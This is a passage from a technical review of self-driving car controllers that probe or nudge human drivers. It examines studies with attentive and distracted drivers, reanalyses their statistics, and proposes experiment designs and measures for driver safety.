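In Sadigh and colleagues' method, the main protection is the collision penalty in r_goal. The penalty is finite, and the software averages it over the belief, so if the belief puts 90% probability on an attentive driver, a crash with a distracted one counts at a tenth of the full penalty. In the study with eight people, the car backed off when drivers were distracted, returning to its own lane, braking less and even reversing from the intersection. That response depends on the car recognizing distraction in time. Sadigh and colleagues write that exploring safely will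 be crucial, and that a probe might itself make a defensive driver more aggressive.

A separate safety controller could set a firmer limit. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) describes one that runs 100 times a second and changes the planned path only as much as needed to ensure that the car always has a collision-free escape manoeuvre, whatever the other driver does next. In demonstrations, the car avoided a collision even when the other driver was careless or trying to hit it. Applied to a probe, this rule would allow a nudge only while the car could still avoid a driver who never responds. It would rule out many of the larger, more informative nudges.

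### Later probing planners

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) offers an alternative to the entropy reward. It uses dual control, in which the car acts both to drive and to learn about the other driver. Its "implicit" planner gets no bonus for information and probes only when it predicts that the information will improve its later driving. The paper compares it with an "explicit" planner that does get a bonus, in 100 runs of each with the driver's aims and awareness uncertain. Both kept collisions low, but the implicit planner consistently drove better overall. In one run, the simulated driver's hidden state changed after six seconds. The implicit planner had approached along the centre of the road, where it could learn about the driver and still escape to the side, and it swerved clear. All the planners without dual control crashed. These results support the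 suspicion that an entropy bonus rewards the wrong information.

Probing can also reveal things that a driver otherwise has no chance to show. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) considers a driver who is following the self-driving car and would like to go faster. A passive observer sees only that the driver matches the car's speed. The paper's planner starts with 30 equally likely values for the driver's desired speed and alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing.

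The car chooses the probes that should change its belief about the driver the most, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its beliefs before and after the probe. This objective differs from reducing entropy when the car is confidently wrong. If evidence lowers its estimated probability that the driver is attentive from 0.88 to 0.5, the car has learned something important, and the divergence counts this as a gain even though entropy rises.

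In the test, the simulated driver wanted to travel at 25 m/s. After 50 seconds, the probing car's most likely value for this speed was 23.56 m/s, while passive observation gave 19.86 m/s. The probing car's estimate was only 0.56 m/s above the cutoff of 23 m/s, but that was enough for the car to slow down and block the driver, who then moved to the faster lane and gained about 20% in speed. Fifty seconds may be acceptable when two cars share a lane for several minutes, but it is too long for a merge, which takes only a few seconds.

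Planners published since 2025 explicitly limit probing. In *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025) present a planner that predicts three possible paths for each surrounding vehicle and stops rewarding the car for gaining information about any path whose risk score is above a threshold. In simulated lane changes among three other vehicles, the car identified the one defensive driver and merged ahead of it. When all three drivers were aggressive, it merged behind them. The threshold may have had no effect, because it was reported as 5 and the paper's formula limits a path's risk score to at most 2.

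The controller in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) simulates 100 futures for each type of behaviour the driver might show, then averages the penalties for the five worst. The car's plan must keep this average, known as conditional value at risk, below a set limit. The car also tries to steer the driver towards cooperative behaviour while it learns how the driver behaves. The sign of the probing term is worth checking before implementing the method, because the printed formula would reward the car for staying uncertain.

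They ran each planner 500 times in each situation, including versions of the 2023 and 2025 planners.

| Planner | Successful merges | Time to merge | Successful intersection crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% |
| Gadginmath and colleagues (2025) | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% |
| Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% |

The simulated drivers reacted predictably to probes, which made the task easier. In fast, dense traffic, the car had little room for a useful probe, and the new planner sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed. Probing may therefore be hardest in the traffic where a car most needs other drivers to make room.

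The simulated driver at the intersection took the car's small advances as a commitment to cross first, and yielded. The car can't easily tell whether the driver was already cooperative or yielded only because of the advances. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) treats lane changes as two-way communication, in which the car learns the driver's preferences while its own actions change the driver's beliefs.

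In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang and colleagues link the safety margin to the car's uncertainty. They represent the driver by a single number, from cooperative to aggressive, and define clarity as

```
β = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)
```

The controller adds a penalty proportional to 1 − β, which encourages the car to probe while it is uncertain. It also requires an extra safety margin proportional to the variance. When the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity (β) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the extra margin shrinks by three quarters. The reward for further probing also shrinks, so the car gradually stops probing without a separate rule. Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from solver error, probing can raise the planned driving cost by at most the penalty's weight times 1 − β. However, if the driver model is wrong but the variance falls anyway, the margin shrinks when it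 should grow.

They tested how much each part contributes in 2,880 simulated merges and intersection crossings.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.01 s |
| Fixed margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.92 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.21 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.63 s |

In these simulations, removing the adaptive margin more than doubled the probing car's collision rate, which is the best evidence so far that probing needs its own safety rule. The fixed-margin car, which simply kept a larger distance, had the fewest collisions, but it was the slowest and completed fewer manoeuvres than the probing car.

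Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the 2018 version of Sadigh's probing controller. It collided in 3.0% of merges and 3.2% of intersection crossings, compared with 1.2% and 1.4% for their own controller. But the rebuilt controller used about a tenth to a seventh as much control effort, and its average clarity was the same in nearly every run, so it may hardly have probed. The simulated drivers in these tests differed in how aggressive they were, and none looked away from the road.

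## Judging the tests on attentive and distracted drivers

The eight-person study by Sadigh and colleagues appears to be the only test of an interactive controller on drivers whom researchers deliberately distracted. The six men and two women were aged 21 to 26 and had a driving licence and at least two years of driving experience. They used the same kind of top-down driving simulator as the ten people in Sadigh's earlier study.

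The self-driving car used the same three probes as in the simulations. Each participant encountered both this car and the passive car in both attentive and distracted drives, and the order of these four combinations varied between participants. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to the road and avoid collisions in the attentive drives, and to play a game on a mobile phone in the distracted drives.

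The test measured the probability that the car assigned to "attentive" during the drive. It averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001). The probing car assigned a higher probability than the passive car when drivers were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted, and this interaction was also significant (F = 1444.8). All four combinations of car type and driver state differed significantly from each other.

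The averages of 0.66 and 0.34 combine both cars and every moment of the drive, including the start, when the car had little evidence. The probing car's averages must therefore have been further apart. But neither figure shows the car's estimate when it had to decide whether to go ahead. In the earlier merge example, moving in was worthwhile only if the probability that the driver would hold speed was below about 15%. If the car still estimated a 34% chance that the driver was distracted at that moment, and its model predicted that distracted drivers would hold speed, it should have waited.

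### What an F value of 3,080 can rest on

An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation that the conditions don't explain. Suppose the researchers had first averaged each person's results, giving eight differences between attentive and distracted driving. F would then be the square of a t value, which gives the standard deviation of those eight differences:

```
t  = √3080.3 ≈ 55.5
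SD = 0.32 · √8 / 55.5 ≈ 0.016
```

Nearly everyone's difference would have to lie between 0.29 and 0.35. Eight people playing a phone game are very unlikely to be that similar.

More plausibly, the analysis counted many readings from each drive. Sadigh and colleagues included time as a variable in a repeated-measures analysis but didn't report the degrees of freedom, which would show how many observations the test used. If the readings in each group had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, an F of 3,080 would require roughly 5,000 to 11,000 independent readings. Eight people driving three scenarios once in each of four conditions would produce 96 drives, so each drive would need about 50 to 110 readings, which a simulator can record in a few seconds.

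Those readings are not independent, because Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one. If an early action makes a driver look distracted, the probability of "attentive" stays low in later readings. Counting every reading as new evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

The basic finding would probably still hold in a better analysis. With one difference per person, an average of 0.32 is significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation is below about 0.38. A larger spread would probably mean that the car's estimates differed in the wrong direction for one or two of the eight people. We can't do the same check for the advantage of probing, because the paper plots the belief for each combination of car and attention but doesn't give the four averages.

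The readings come from only eight people, no matter how the researchers analyse them. Even if the car had handled all eight distracted drivers safely, its failure rate with such drivers could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

### What the drivers and the car did

Sadigh and colleagues also plotted how people drove. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a car that nudged in or braked in front of them, while distracted drivers tended to stay closer. At the intersection, attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the car through. These differences were much smaller with the passive car.

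The probing car backed off from distracted drivers, for example by returning to its own lane. Sadigh and colleagues attribute this to the car's reward, which balances probing against safety. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because detecting distraction would be useless if the car merged anyway.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because the plots show only average paths, with a band for the standard error. That band shows uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual drives. If the car returned to its lane in seven drives and came within a few centimetres of the driver's car in the eighth, the average would still show a car returning to its lane. The paper doesn't report collisions, near misses or the smallest gap in any drive.

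The car may also have backed off without making much use of its belief about the driver. A distracted driver who doesn't slow down ends up closer to the car, and the collision penalty then pushes the car away whatever its belief. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third car that nudged out in the same way but never updated its belief. If that car had backed off just as early, identifying distraction would have added nothing to safety.

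Scarì and colleagues criticize the study for relying mostly on visual inspection of averaged trajectories and for systematically analyzing only coarse outcomes, such as whether the human yielded. The first criticism is fair, because only the plots support the claims about how attentive and distracted people drove and how the car withdrew.

The second criticism doesn't fit the 2016 paper, which statistically analyzed the car's belief, not who yielded. Scarì and colleagues cite the 2018 article, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, which combines this study with Sadigh's earlier study of ten drivers. They may have merged the two, since the ten-driver study did measure who crossed the intersection first. Even in that study, Sadigh also tested participants' speed and their position across the road.

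The researchers tested the car's estimate thoroughly but hardly tested the drivers' behaviour, so the results give little support for a claim about safety. In a 2020 overview, Sadigh wrote that the user studies suggest such cars can change lanes and coordinate at intersections "safely and efficiently". The two 2016 studies show that the car can change what people do and estimate which instructions they are following, but neither study measured how much danger the drivers were in.

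### Whether a phone game stands in for distraction

Only the attentive drivers were asked to avoid collisions, and the controller's two driver models differ in how much weight they give to avoiding collisions. Some of the difference in driving may therefore have come from what people were trying to do rather than where they were looking. Giving everyone the same instruction about collisions would have avoided this problem.

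A phone game imitates some distraction reasonably well, since it occupies a driver's eyes, hands and mind, but many real lapses are shorter. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, point out that every driver sometimes looks away from the road or stops paying attention to it, for example to adjust the controls or reach for something. Drivers on a road can also wait for a quiet moment before looking down, whereas these participants had been told to play.

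The simulator could have made distraction look worse or milder than it is. Nobody could get hurt, so people may have neglected the road more than they would in a real car. But the view from above let a participant see the whole scene in one glance.

The experiment labeled participants "distracted" for the whole drive, but they probably glanced up at times because they had to steer. Like the method, it treated the driver's state as fixed, so it couldn't test what happens when a driver looks away just after passing a probe.

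### Late reactions and missing ones

Both of the controller's driver models respond immediately, which research on how people avoid collisions suggests is too quick. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulated a driver who has to perceive a hazard, become convinced that the current plan is unsuitable, and move a foot between pedals. In one example, a vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the simulated driver, though not distracted, starts braking only after 1.4 seconds. Perceiving the hazard takes 0.6 seconds, deciding on a new plan takes another 0.6 seconds, and changing pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

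We can apply that delay to the braking probe from the previous section, in which the car slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then takes two more seconds to recover its speed. If the driver behind does nothing, the gap shrinks by 8 metres. A driver who reacts after 1.4 seconds starts braking when the gap has shrunk by 2 metres. A driver who looks at a phone for the first two seconds, and then needs the same 1.4 seconds to react, starts braking when the gap has shrunk by 7.6 metres and the probe is almost over. Neither of the controller's models represents a driver who does nothing throughout a probe and brakes afterwards.

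The previous section explained how reaction time can make an attentive driver look distracted at first. The car can also make the opposite mistake when a distracted driver reacts late. If the driver looks up in alarm and brakes hard, the car may raise its probability of "attentive", even though the reaction came dangerously late, because hard braking fits the attentive model much better than the distracted one. A controller could avoid this mistake by considering when a reaction begins as well as how strong it is.

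Small probes can also be invisible. Schumann and colleagues assume that drivers judge a vehicle's motion from how quickly its image grows, and cannot perceive growth below a threshold. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, which is getting closer at speed Δv, the rate of growth is approximately

```
W · Δv / d²
```

When the distance doubles, the speed difference must be four times as large for the driver to see it. When Schumann and colleagues removed this threshold, the simulated driver reacted faster than people do at long following distances. An attentive driver who leaves a generous gap may therefore miss a gentle braking probe and be classified as distracted.

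Drivers may also see a manoeuvre and still wait. Schumann and colleagues compared their model with a study by Johnson and colleagues at the University of Leeds, in which an oncoming vehicle steered towards the participant's lane. Participants typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of that movement to brake or steer. When the vehicle headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most of them crashed. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to drivers expecting others to return to their own lane, and struggling to choose an escape while the other vehicle's path is uncertain. A nudge from an adjacent lane is much less urgent, but an attentive driver could similarly assume that the car is drifting and will correct itself.

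Some people don't react at all. Ziraldo and colleagues, in Guelph, Canada, had a simulated vehicle turn right into the participant's path without yielding. In the harder version, the vehicle never stopped before turning, and about 10% of the 26 participants, only two or three people, crashed without any noticeable reaction. Nobody knows why. Schumann and colleagues suggest that they may have been distracted, which their model doesn't account for.

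The rest of their results suggest that slow replanning contributes to crashes even when drivers are attentive. The full model often crashed in the harder version of the test, as people did, but a variant that replanned as soon as it detected a change avoided every crash. Sadigh's best-response driver model also responds without delay, so a controller that plans around it will tend to overestimate how well people can get out of its way.

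Giving the distracted driver a lower weight on collisions doesn't solve this problem. A designer could instead model distraction as missing information, as some researchers in the previous section did, and add a realistic reaction time. The controller could then plan for a driver who reacts late, though it would need more computation to consider several moments when the driver might look up.

### Later tests with people

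Later tests of interactive controllers, several of which Scarì and colleagues reviewed, have involved more participants but apparently no distracted ones. Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested lane changes with 20 people, focusing on how well the controller estimated aggressiveness. Hang and colleagues (2023) put several human drivers in the same simulated traffic, each with a view from the driver's seat, but mainly compared the controller with people making the same lane change. Li and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people how safe and comfortable they felt at intersections and recorded their brain activity, but each participant encountered the controller only three times.

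Scarì and colleagues' review doesn't mention distraction in any of these later studies, and their own experiment wasn't designed to test distracted drivers. The recent probing planners described in the previous section were tested on simulated drivers who varied in aims, aggressiveness or willingness to cooperate. The evidence about distracted people has therefore not improved along with the planners.

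Sadigh and colleagues wrote that they had also not tested whether drivers accept being probed, and that people might not always react well. An attentive driver may be annoyed when a car brakes for no visible reason. The same manoeuvre might usefully warn a distracted driver, or it might frighten them.

### The reference drivers that industry uses

Companies and regulators also use models of human drivers to judge self-driving cars, but these models serve as reference drivers, showing what a good human would have done in the self-driving car's place. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers models from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe and from Japan. One of the survey's criteria for a "careful" driver model is perceiving risk in time.

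Waymo has used a driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Kusano and colleagues describe how the company tests its software and NIEON in the same conflicts, each started by another road user, and compares their collisions and risk of serious injury. Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as NIEON across groups of related scenarios, but not in every scenario.

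NIEON is a demanding standard. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo also gives it an unfair advantage over people by simulating braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counting only the best result. Kusano and colleagues say no human driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away at times.

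In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), based on the research by Schumann and colleagues. While NIEON mainly models when a person might react, ReD also simulates how a careful and competent driver updates beliefs, deals with uncertainty about other people's intentions, and chooses between braking and swerving. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a conflict and avoids it. Waymo uses ReD to assess how well its software avoids crashes, and has released the research code under a non-commercial licence.

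NIEON and ReD set a high standard for the self-driving car when somebody else makes a mistake. But in a probe, the self-driving car creates the situation and the human has to respond. Using either model to simulate that human would make the test too easy, because the simulated driver would always be watching the road. A controller could pass the test and still be dangerous to a driver who is reading a message.

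Crash records include drivers in every state of attention. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymo vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo vehicles were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than the human-driven ones. This is reassuring about how Waymo's cars behave in front of other drivers. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it doesn't show whether a deliberate nudge or braking probe is safe when the driver behind is looking down.

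### A test that would answer the question

A useful test would show whether a controller that probes can merge ahead of attentive drivers without putting distracted drivers in more danger than a human driver merging would. It should use a simulator with a view from the driver's seat and working mirrors, because noticing the merging car is part of the task.

Participants would drive along a motorway while another vehicle tries to merge before its lane ends. That vehicle could be one of four types:

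- the probing controller
- the same controller with passive estimation
- the same controller with its belief fixed at the starting value
- a human driver in a linked simulator.

All four cars need the same reason to merge, so that the passive car can't look safe simply by staying away. The fixed-belief car would show whether estimating the driver's attention changes the outcome.

Each participant would drive without another task, with a phone task, and with a spoken task that occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free. Researchers would give the same safety instructions each time. An eye tracker would record where the driver looks, and the software would start some merges while the driver is looking at the phone and others while the driver is watching the road. The analysis could then use the recorded glances instead of assuming that participants followed instructions.

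Participants should not learn to expect a probe. Ziraldo and colleagues put each of their 52 participants through three conflicts, but reaction times and crash rates changed so much with repetition that Schumann and colleagues used only each participant's first response. Varying the order of conditions, as in the eight-person study, spreads this effect across the conditions but does not remove it. It would be better for each participant to meet only one type of merging vehicle, with long stretches of ordinary traffic between encounters, and for researchers to report first encounters separately.

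| What to find out | What to measure |
|---|---|
| How much danger the driver was in | Collisions, shortest time to collision, hardest braking |
| Whether the driver noticed | Time to the first glance at the car and to the first reaction, with missing reactions counted |
| Whether the car's estimate was right | Probability of "attentive" at the last moment the car could turn back, compared with the driver's gaze |
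| Whether the car influenced the driver | Merges completed ahead of the driver, time taken |
| What the driver thought of it | Perceived safety, workload, acceptance of probing |

The estimate also needs to be calibrated. In encounters where the car puts the probability that the driver is attentive at about 90%, the driver should be watching the road in about 90% of those encounters. Researchers should look separately at cases where the car was confident that a distracted driver was attentive, because it will push in front of those drivers.

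The number of drivers needed depends on the outcome being measured. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the shortest time to collision takes about 63 drivers for each type of vehicle, if each driver contributes one average. Comparing near-miss rates takes many more drivers. Suppose a merging human driver causes a near miss in 5% of encounters with distracted drivers. Detecting an increase to 10% would take about 430 independent encounters for each type of vehicle. If each driver has six encounters, and results from the same driver are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.2), it would take about 145 drivers per type.

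It would be sensible to run the smaller study first and the larger one only for controllers that pass. Even the larger study couldn't establish that collisions are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of distracted drivers would crash, researchers would need to test about 300 of them once each and observe no collisions.

Researchers can use simulated drivers to reject bad controllers before testing any on people. They could adapt the code behind ReD by interrupting the simulated driver's observations for periods of different lengths, then test each controller with the adapted model. They would first have to check that model against recordings of people looking away, because Schumann and colleagues fitted the original without modeling distraction. Schumann and colleagues also assumed that the other vehicle doesn't react to the driver, which isn't true of a car with an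 interactive controller.

The researchers should warn participants that other vehicles may drive unpredictably, let them stop at any time, and explain the probing afterwards. They should also decide in advance how many collisions would end the test of a controller. Nobody should deliberately distract drivers on a public road. On a test track, a soft dummy vehicle can take the distracted driver's place and replay the late and missing reactions recorded in the simulator.

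Researchers should run a separate safety controller, like the one Leung and colleagues describe, on the track and in any later road trial, and record every time it intervenes. If a probing car avoids collisions only because the safety controller keeps correcting it, its driver model is failing, and collision counts alone would not reveal this.

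## Measuring what the controller does to ordinary drivers

Most drivers who meet a self-driving car are watching the road, but the encounter can still be difficult for them. Scarì and colleagues developed a framework for measuring these difficulties, then used it to test a version of the controller from the 2018 article *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*.

### One measure from each of four domains

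The framework sorts 15 things that an experimenter could assess into four domains:

- interaction effect, which is how the encounter leaves the driver feeling, including trust and perceived safety
- interaction perception, which is how the driver interprets the car's behaviour
- interaction effort, which includes the driver's workload
- interaction ability, which is how well the car handles the encounter.

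An experimenter can apply it as a procedure:

1. Choose a traffic situation and have pairs of human drivers go through it repeatedly. These encounters are the human-human baseline.
2. Choose at least one measure from each domain and record all of them.
3. Replace one of the drivers with the controller, keep the road and the starting conditions the same, and record the same measures again.
4. Compare drivers in the same role. Merging takes more looking around than staying in a lane, so comparing a merging driver with one already on the motorway would say little about the car.

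The table gives one usable measure for each domain.

| Domain | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Perceived safety, which drivers report with buttons on the steering wheel | Reporting is an extra task, and drivers may neglect it when they are busiest |
| Perception | Drivers' predictions of the car's next move, and their confidence in them | Asking during the drive interrupts it, and asking afterwards relies on memory |
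| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car, from an eye tracker | People look at cars for other reasons too |
| Ability | Collisions, and how often the car merges ahead | Collisions are rare, and a pushy car merges ahead more often |

The measures are more informative together. A driver who looks at the car for a long time may just be careful if they then predict its next move correctly, but is probably confused if they predict it wrongly. Researchers can also test what drivers have understood by freezing the simulation at a random moment and asking them about the traffic, but this interrupts the driving.

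### Twenty drivers at a merge

Scarì and colleagues recruited 20 people in ten pairs, most of them students or researchers at Delft. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker and saw the road from the driver's seat. One vehicle was on a single-lane motorway and the other on a ramp that joined it. Cruise control held both speeds until the start of the merging lane, where the participants took over. This let the researchers set how the vehicles approached each other.

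After ten practice runs against each other, each participant drove 40 trials in random order. The second participant drove the other vehicle in 20 trials, and it was automated in the other 20. In each set of 20, participants merged onto the motorway in half the trials and were already on it in the rest. The researchers told participants that they would only meet each other and didn't mention automated cars, so opinions about self-driving cars could not affect the results. The automated cars were green or grey, and the participants' cars were yellow or blue.

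Participants looked at the automated car for significantly longer in total than at the other person's car, whether they were merging or already on the motorway. They also reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, when the merging vehicle crossed the lane marking. In their discussion, Scarì and colleagues mention this drop in perceived safety only for participants who were merging.

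On a questionnaire afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said cars of different colours had behaved differently. They rated the difference at an average of 3.75 out of 5. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and others called the automated cars aggressive or hard to predict. Seven of the 13 said they became more cautious in response, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead.

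### Collisions and who went first

Scarì and colleagues report 200 trials for each of the four conditions. With another person, there were two collisions when the participant was on the motorway and one when the participant was merging. With the automated car, there were five and six, respectively. They conclude that the automated car didn't significantly increase the collision risk.

The human-human figures need checking. Whenever two participants met, one was on the motorway and the other was merging, so the two human conditions seem to describe the same 200 encounters, each from one driver's side. A collision involves both drivers, so the two conditions should then have the same number of collisions, but one has two and the other has one. The paper may have counted each of three collisions under only one driver's condition.

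The comparison depends on the number of encounters with a person. If the rates are 3 in 400 with a person and 11 in 400 with the automated car, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.055, just short of significance. If the 3 came from only 200 encounters, the rates are 1.5% and 2.75%, and the p-value is about 0.4. Both calculations treat repeated trials by the same people as independent, so they overstate the evidence.

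Neither count shows that the car was as safe as a human driver. The second count is compatible with the automated car colliding anywhere from about half as often as a human driver to about six times as often. To detect a doubling of the collision rate from 1.5% to 3%, researchers would need about 1,500 encounters with each type of driver, and more if each participant contributed many of them.

The car already on the motorway usually stayed ahead of the one merging. When the automated car was merging, it got in ahead about as often as a human driver did, with no significant difference, so the controller showed no clear advantage in getting people to make room. The experiment may have left little room for an advantage to appear, because the researchers set the cars' approach speeds and positions. In an earlier merging study by Siebinga and colleagues, these largely decided who went first.

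When the participant was merging, the type of driver on the motorway did make a significant difference (p = 0.024). The paper's wording suggests that people merged ahead of the automated car less often than ahead of another person. The car may have persuaded them to wait, or they may have kept away from it because they didn't trust it. One participant reported being much more careful around the green and grey cars and letting them go first.

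Scarì and colleagues chart the merge-order percentages but in the text discuss only the direction and significance of the differences. Scarì (2024) released the data, *Data underlying the MSc. thesis*, without restrictions on reuse, so other researchers can recompute the percentages and check the number of human encounters.

### How much of the effect comes from the controller

Drivers may have been reacting to this particular car rather than to interactive planning in general. To fit the controller into the simulator, the researchers replaced its model of the car's motion with a bicycle model, which represents a car by one front and one rear wheel. They also changed its limits on acceleration and steering and retuned the weights in its reward function. One participant said the automated cars would "slow down, skid and crash", which sounds like the cars had trouble following their planned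 motion.

Testing a car with the same steering, brakes and acceleration limits but an ordinary planner would help separate these explanations. If drivers watched that car just as long and felt just as unsafe, their reactions would probably be due to the way the simulated car moved. The experiment compared the automated car only with people, so it measured the car's effect on drivers but could not isolate the effect of planning around their responses.

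Looking time is also an indirect sign of effort. The software counted participants as looking at the other car when they turned their gaze sideways at least as far as that car's direction, or by more than 50 degrees. As the other car pulls ahead, the angle to it shrinks, so even a small sideways glance can count. When participants were merging, they seem to have let the automated car go first more often, so its position alone could explain some of the extra looking.

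The comparison used total looking time rather than the proportion of the encounter spent looking. If merges with the automated car took longer, total looking time could have risen even if the proportion stayed the same. Reporting both figures would settle this. Familiarity may also have affected looking time, because participants had practised ten times with each other before they met the automated car.

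The simulator had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to see a vehicle behind or beside them. Some said this felt unlike real driving and that the headset was tiring. With mirrors, drivers could check the other car with a glance, so the difference in looking time might be smaller. Tired participants may also have turned their heads less in later trials.

Scarì and colleagues left the collisions out of all later analyses because they wanted to study typical merges. Since 11 of the 14 collisions involved the automated car, this mostly removed that car's worst encounters. Those 11 made up less than 3% of its trials, so including them would probably have changed the averages little. Still, a full assessment should report separately how drivers behaved and felt before a collision.

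The questionnaire asked about the cars' colours, which may have encouraged participants to find differences between the cars. Researchers could check this by giving the same human driver a yellow car in some trials and an orange one in others. If many participants still described different driving styles, the 13 out of 20 result would be weaker evidence of a real difference.

Despite these problems, the gaze data, the safety reports and many of the comments all support the conclusion that this version of the controller was harder to deal with than a human driver. The evidence is reasonable, since the participants didn't know that they were meeting an automated car. They were all free to pay attention, though. A car that takes longer to understand would probably be even harder for a driver using a phone, who has less time to look, but neither this experiment nor the 2016 study of distracted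 drivers measured that.

### Changing a driver's decision with a small change of speed

Experiments with scripted cars can isolate the effect of a single movement, because the car does the same thing each time. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, asked 19 people to turn left repeatedly at an intersection in a driving simulator. A truck blocked each participant's view, then drove off to reveal an automated car 80 metres away in the opposite lane. The car had right of way and would arrive in 4.5 or 5.5 seconds if it kept its initial speed. The researchers had told participants that these cars were fully automated.

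The car either kept a constant speed or began one of four manoeuvres after a quarter of a second. In a brief slowdown, it braked at 4 m/s² for one second, then accelerated back to its original speed over the next second. A long slowdown lasted two seconds and left the car 8 m/s slower. The other two were the reverse of these. Participants decided whether to turn before or after the car, and could press a button whenever they found its behaviour confusing, weird or unintuitive.

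Zgonnikov and colleagues analysed almost all of the 3,800 decisions with a regression. The odds below, converted from its coefficients, are relative to those for a car at constant speed. Asterisks mark effects that were not significant.

| Car's manoeuvre | Odds of the driver turning first | Odds of a negative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brief slowdown | 1.6 times as high | 2.1 times as high |
| Long slowdown | 4.5 times as high | 31 times as high |
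| Brief acceleration | 0.9 times as high* | 1.6 times as high* |
| Long acceleration | 0.5 times as high | 0.9 times as high* |

A small manoeuvre can therefore affect a driver's decision, but the brief one worked only when it encouraged the driver to go. A merging controller, however, usually needs the other driver to hold back. The long acceleration did make people wait more often, but a car that speeds up by 8 m/s towards an intersection would do more harm if somebody turned anyway.

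The researchers explained the decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which a driver gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for going or for waiting. With TTA as the time in which the car would arrive at its current speed, and d as its distance in metres, the best-fitting version is:

```
dx/dt = 0.55 · (TTA + 0.005 · d − 6.8) + noise
```

The driver goes if x reaches 1.3 and waits if it reaches −1.3. The starting value is about 0.87, already close to the threshold for going, perhaps because participants were told to turn left every time. When the car is 80 metres and 4.5 seconds away, the expression in brackets is −1.9, so the evidence drifts towards waiting, though noise can still push it over the threshold for going. Decisions to go are therefore quicker than decisions to wait.

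Unlike Sadigh's driver model, this one takes time to reach a decision and isn't given the car's plan. The researchers fitted it only to the constant-speed and long manoeuvres, and it also predicted most of the results for the brief ones. But the same 19 people provided the data for both, so the test gives little evidence of how well the model would predict other drivers.

The model also shows why a brief slowdown could be dangerous. Suppose the car starts 4.5 seconds away. At its slowest point, it looks 4.3 seconds away to a driver who assumes it will keep its current speed, compared with 3.2 seconds for a car that never slowed down. But it then speeds up and arrives 3.5 seconds after that point. The slowdown makes the gap look about 1.1 seconds longer but adds only about 0.2 seconds, so a driver who turns because of it will be crossing in front of an accelerating car.

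Zgonnikov and colleagues don't recommend using such nudges yet. They point out that the brief slowdown is ambiguous, because the car appears to yield and then goes first. Participants sometimes rated it negatively, and the car's passengers might dislike it too. This is another reason to check what happens after a driver responds to an interactive controller, since a plan can produce the predicted response and still leave the driver with less time than they expected.

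### Cars that adapt to the other driver

A car can also take account of other drivers without planning to influence them. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), 50 people from New York City drove through intersections in virtual reality and met three types of automated car. One type always yielded and another never did. The third, which the researchers call contingent, used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to cross. It slowed down and kept checking the network's output until crossing seemed appropriate.

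Every participant met each car in four situations, making 12 trials. All the cars first matched the participant's speed so that both vehicles would reach the intersection at about the same time. Participants knew they would meet automated cars. After each trial, they rated their stress, relaxation and hesitance.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* later used the same drives to study how people braked and accelerated. It also includes counts of who crossed first. The table combines those counts with Yang and colleagues' ratings. A positive rating means more stress or hesitance than with the adaptive car.

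| Type of car | Human crossed first | Difference in stress | Difference in hesitance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 116 of 200 (58%) | – | – |
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | +0.49 | +0.39 |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | +0.78 | −0.02 |

The car that never yielded was the most stressful of the three, but it would score highly on a test that counted only who went first, because it crossed ahead of the driver 95% of the time. Drivers hesitated no more with it than with the adaptive car. Of the 34 people who commented on it, 20 called it aggressive, although some found it easy to deal with because its intention was clear.

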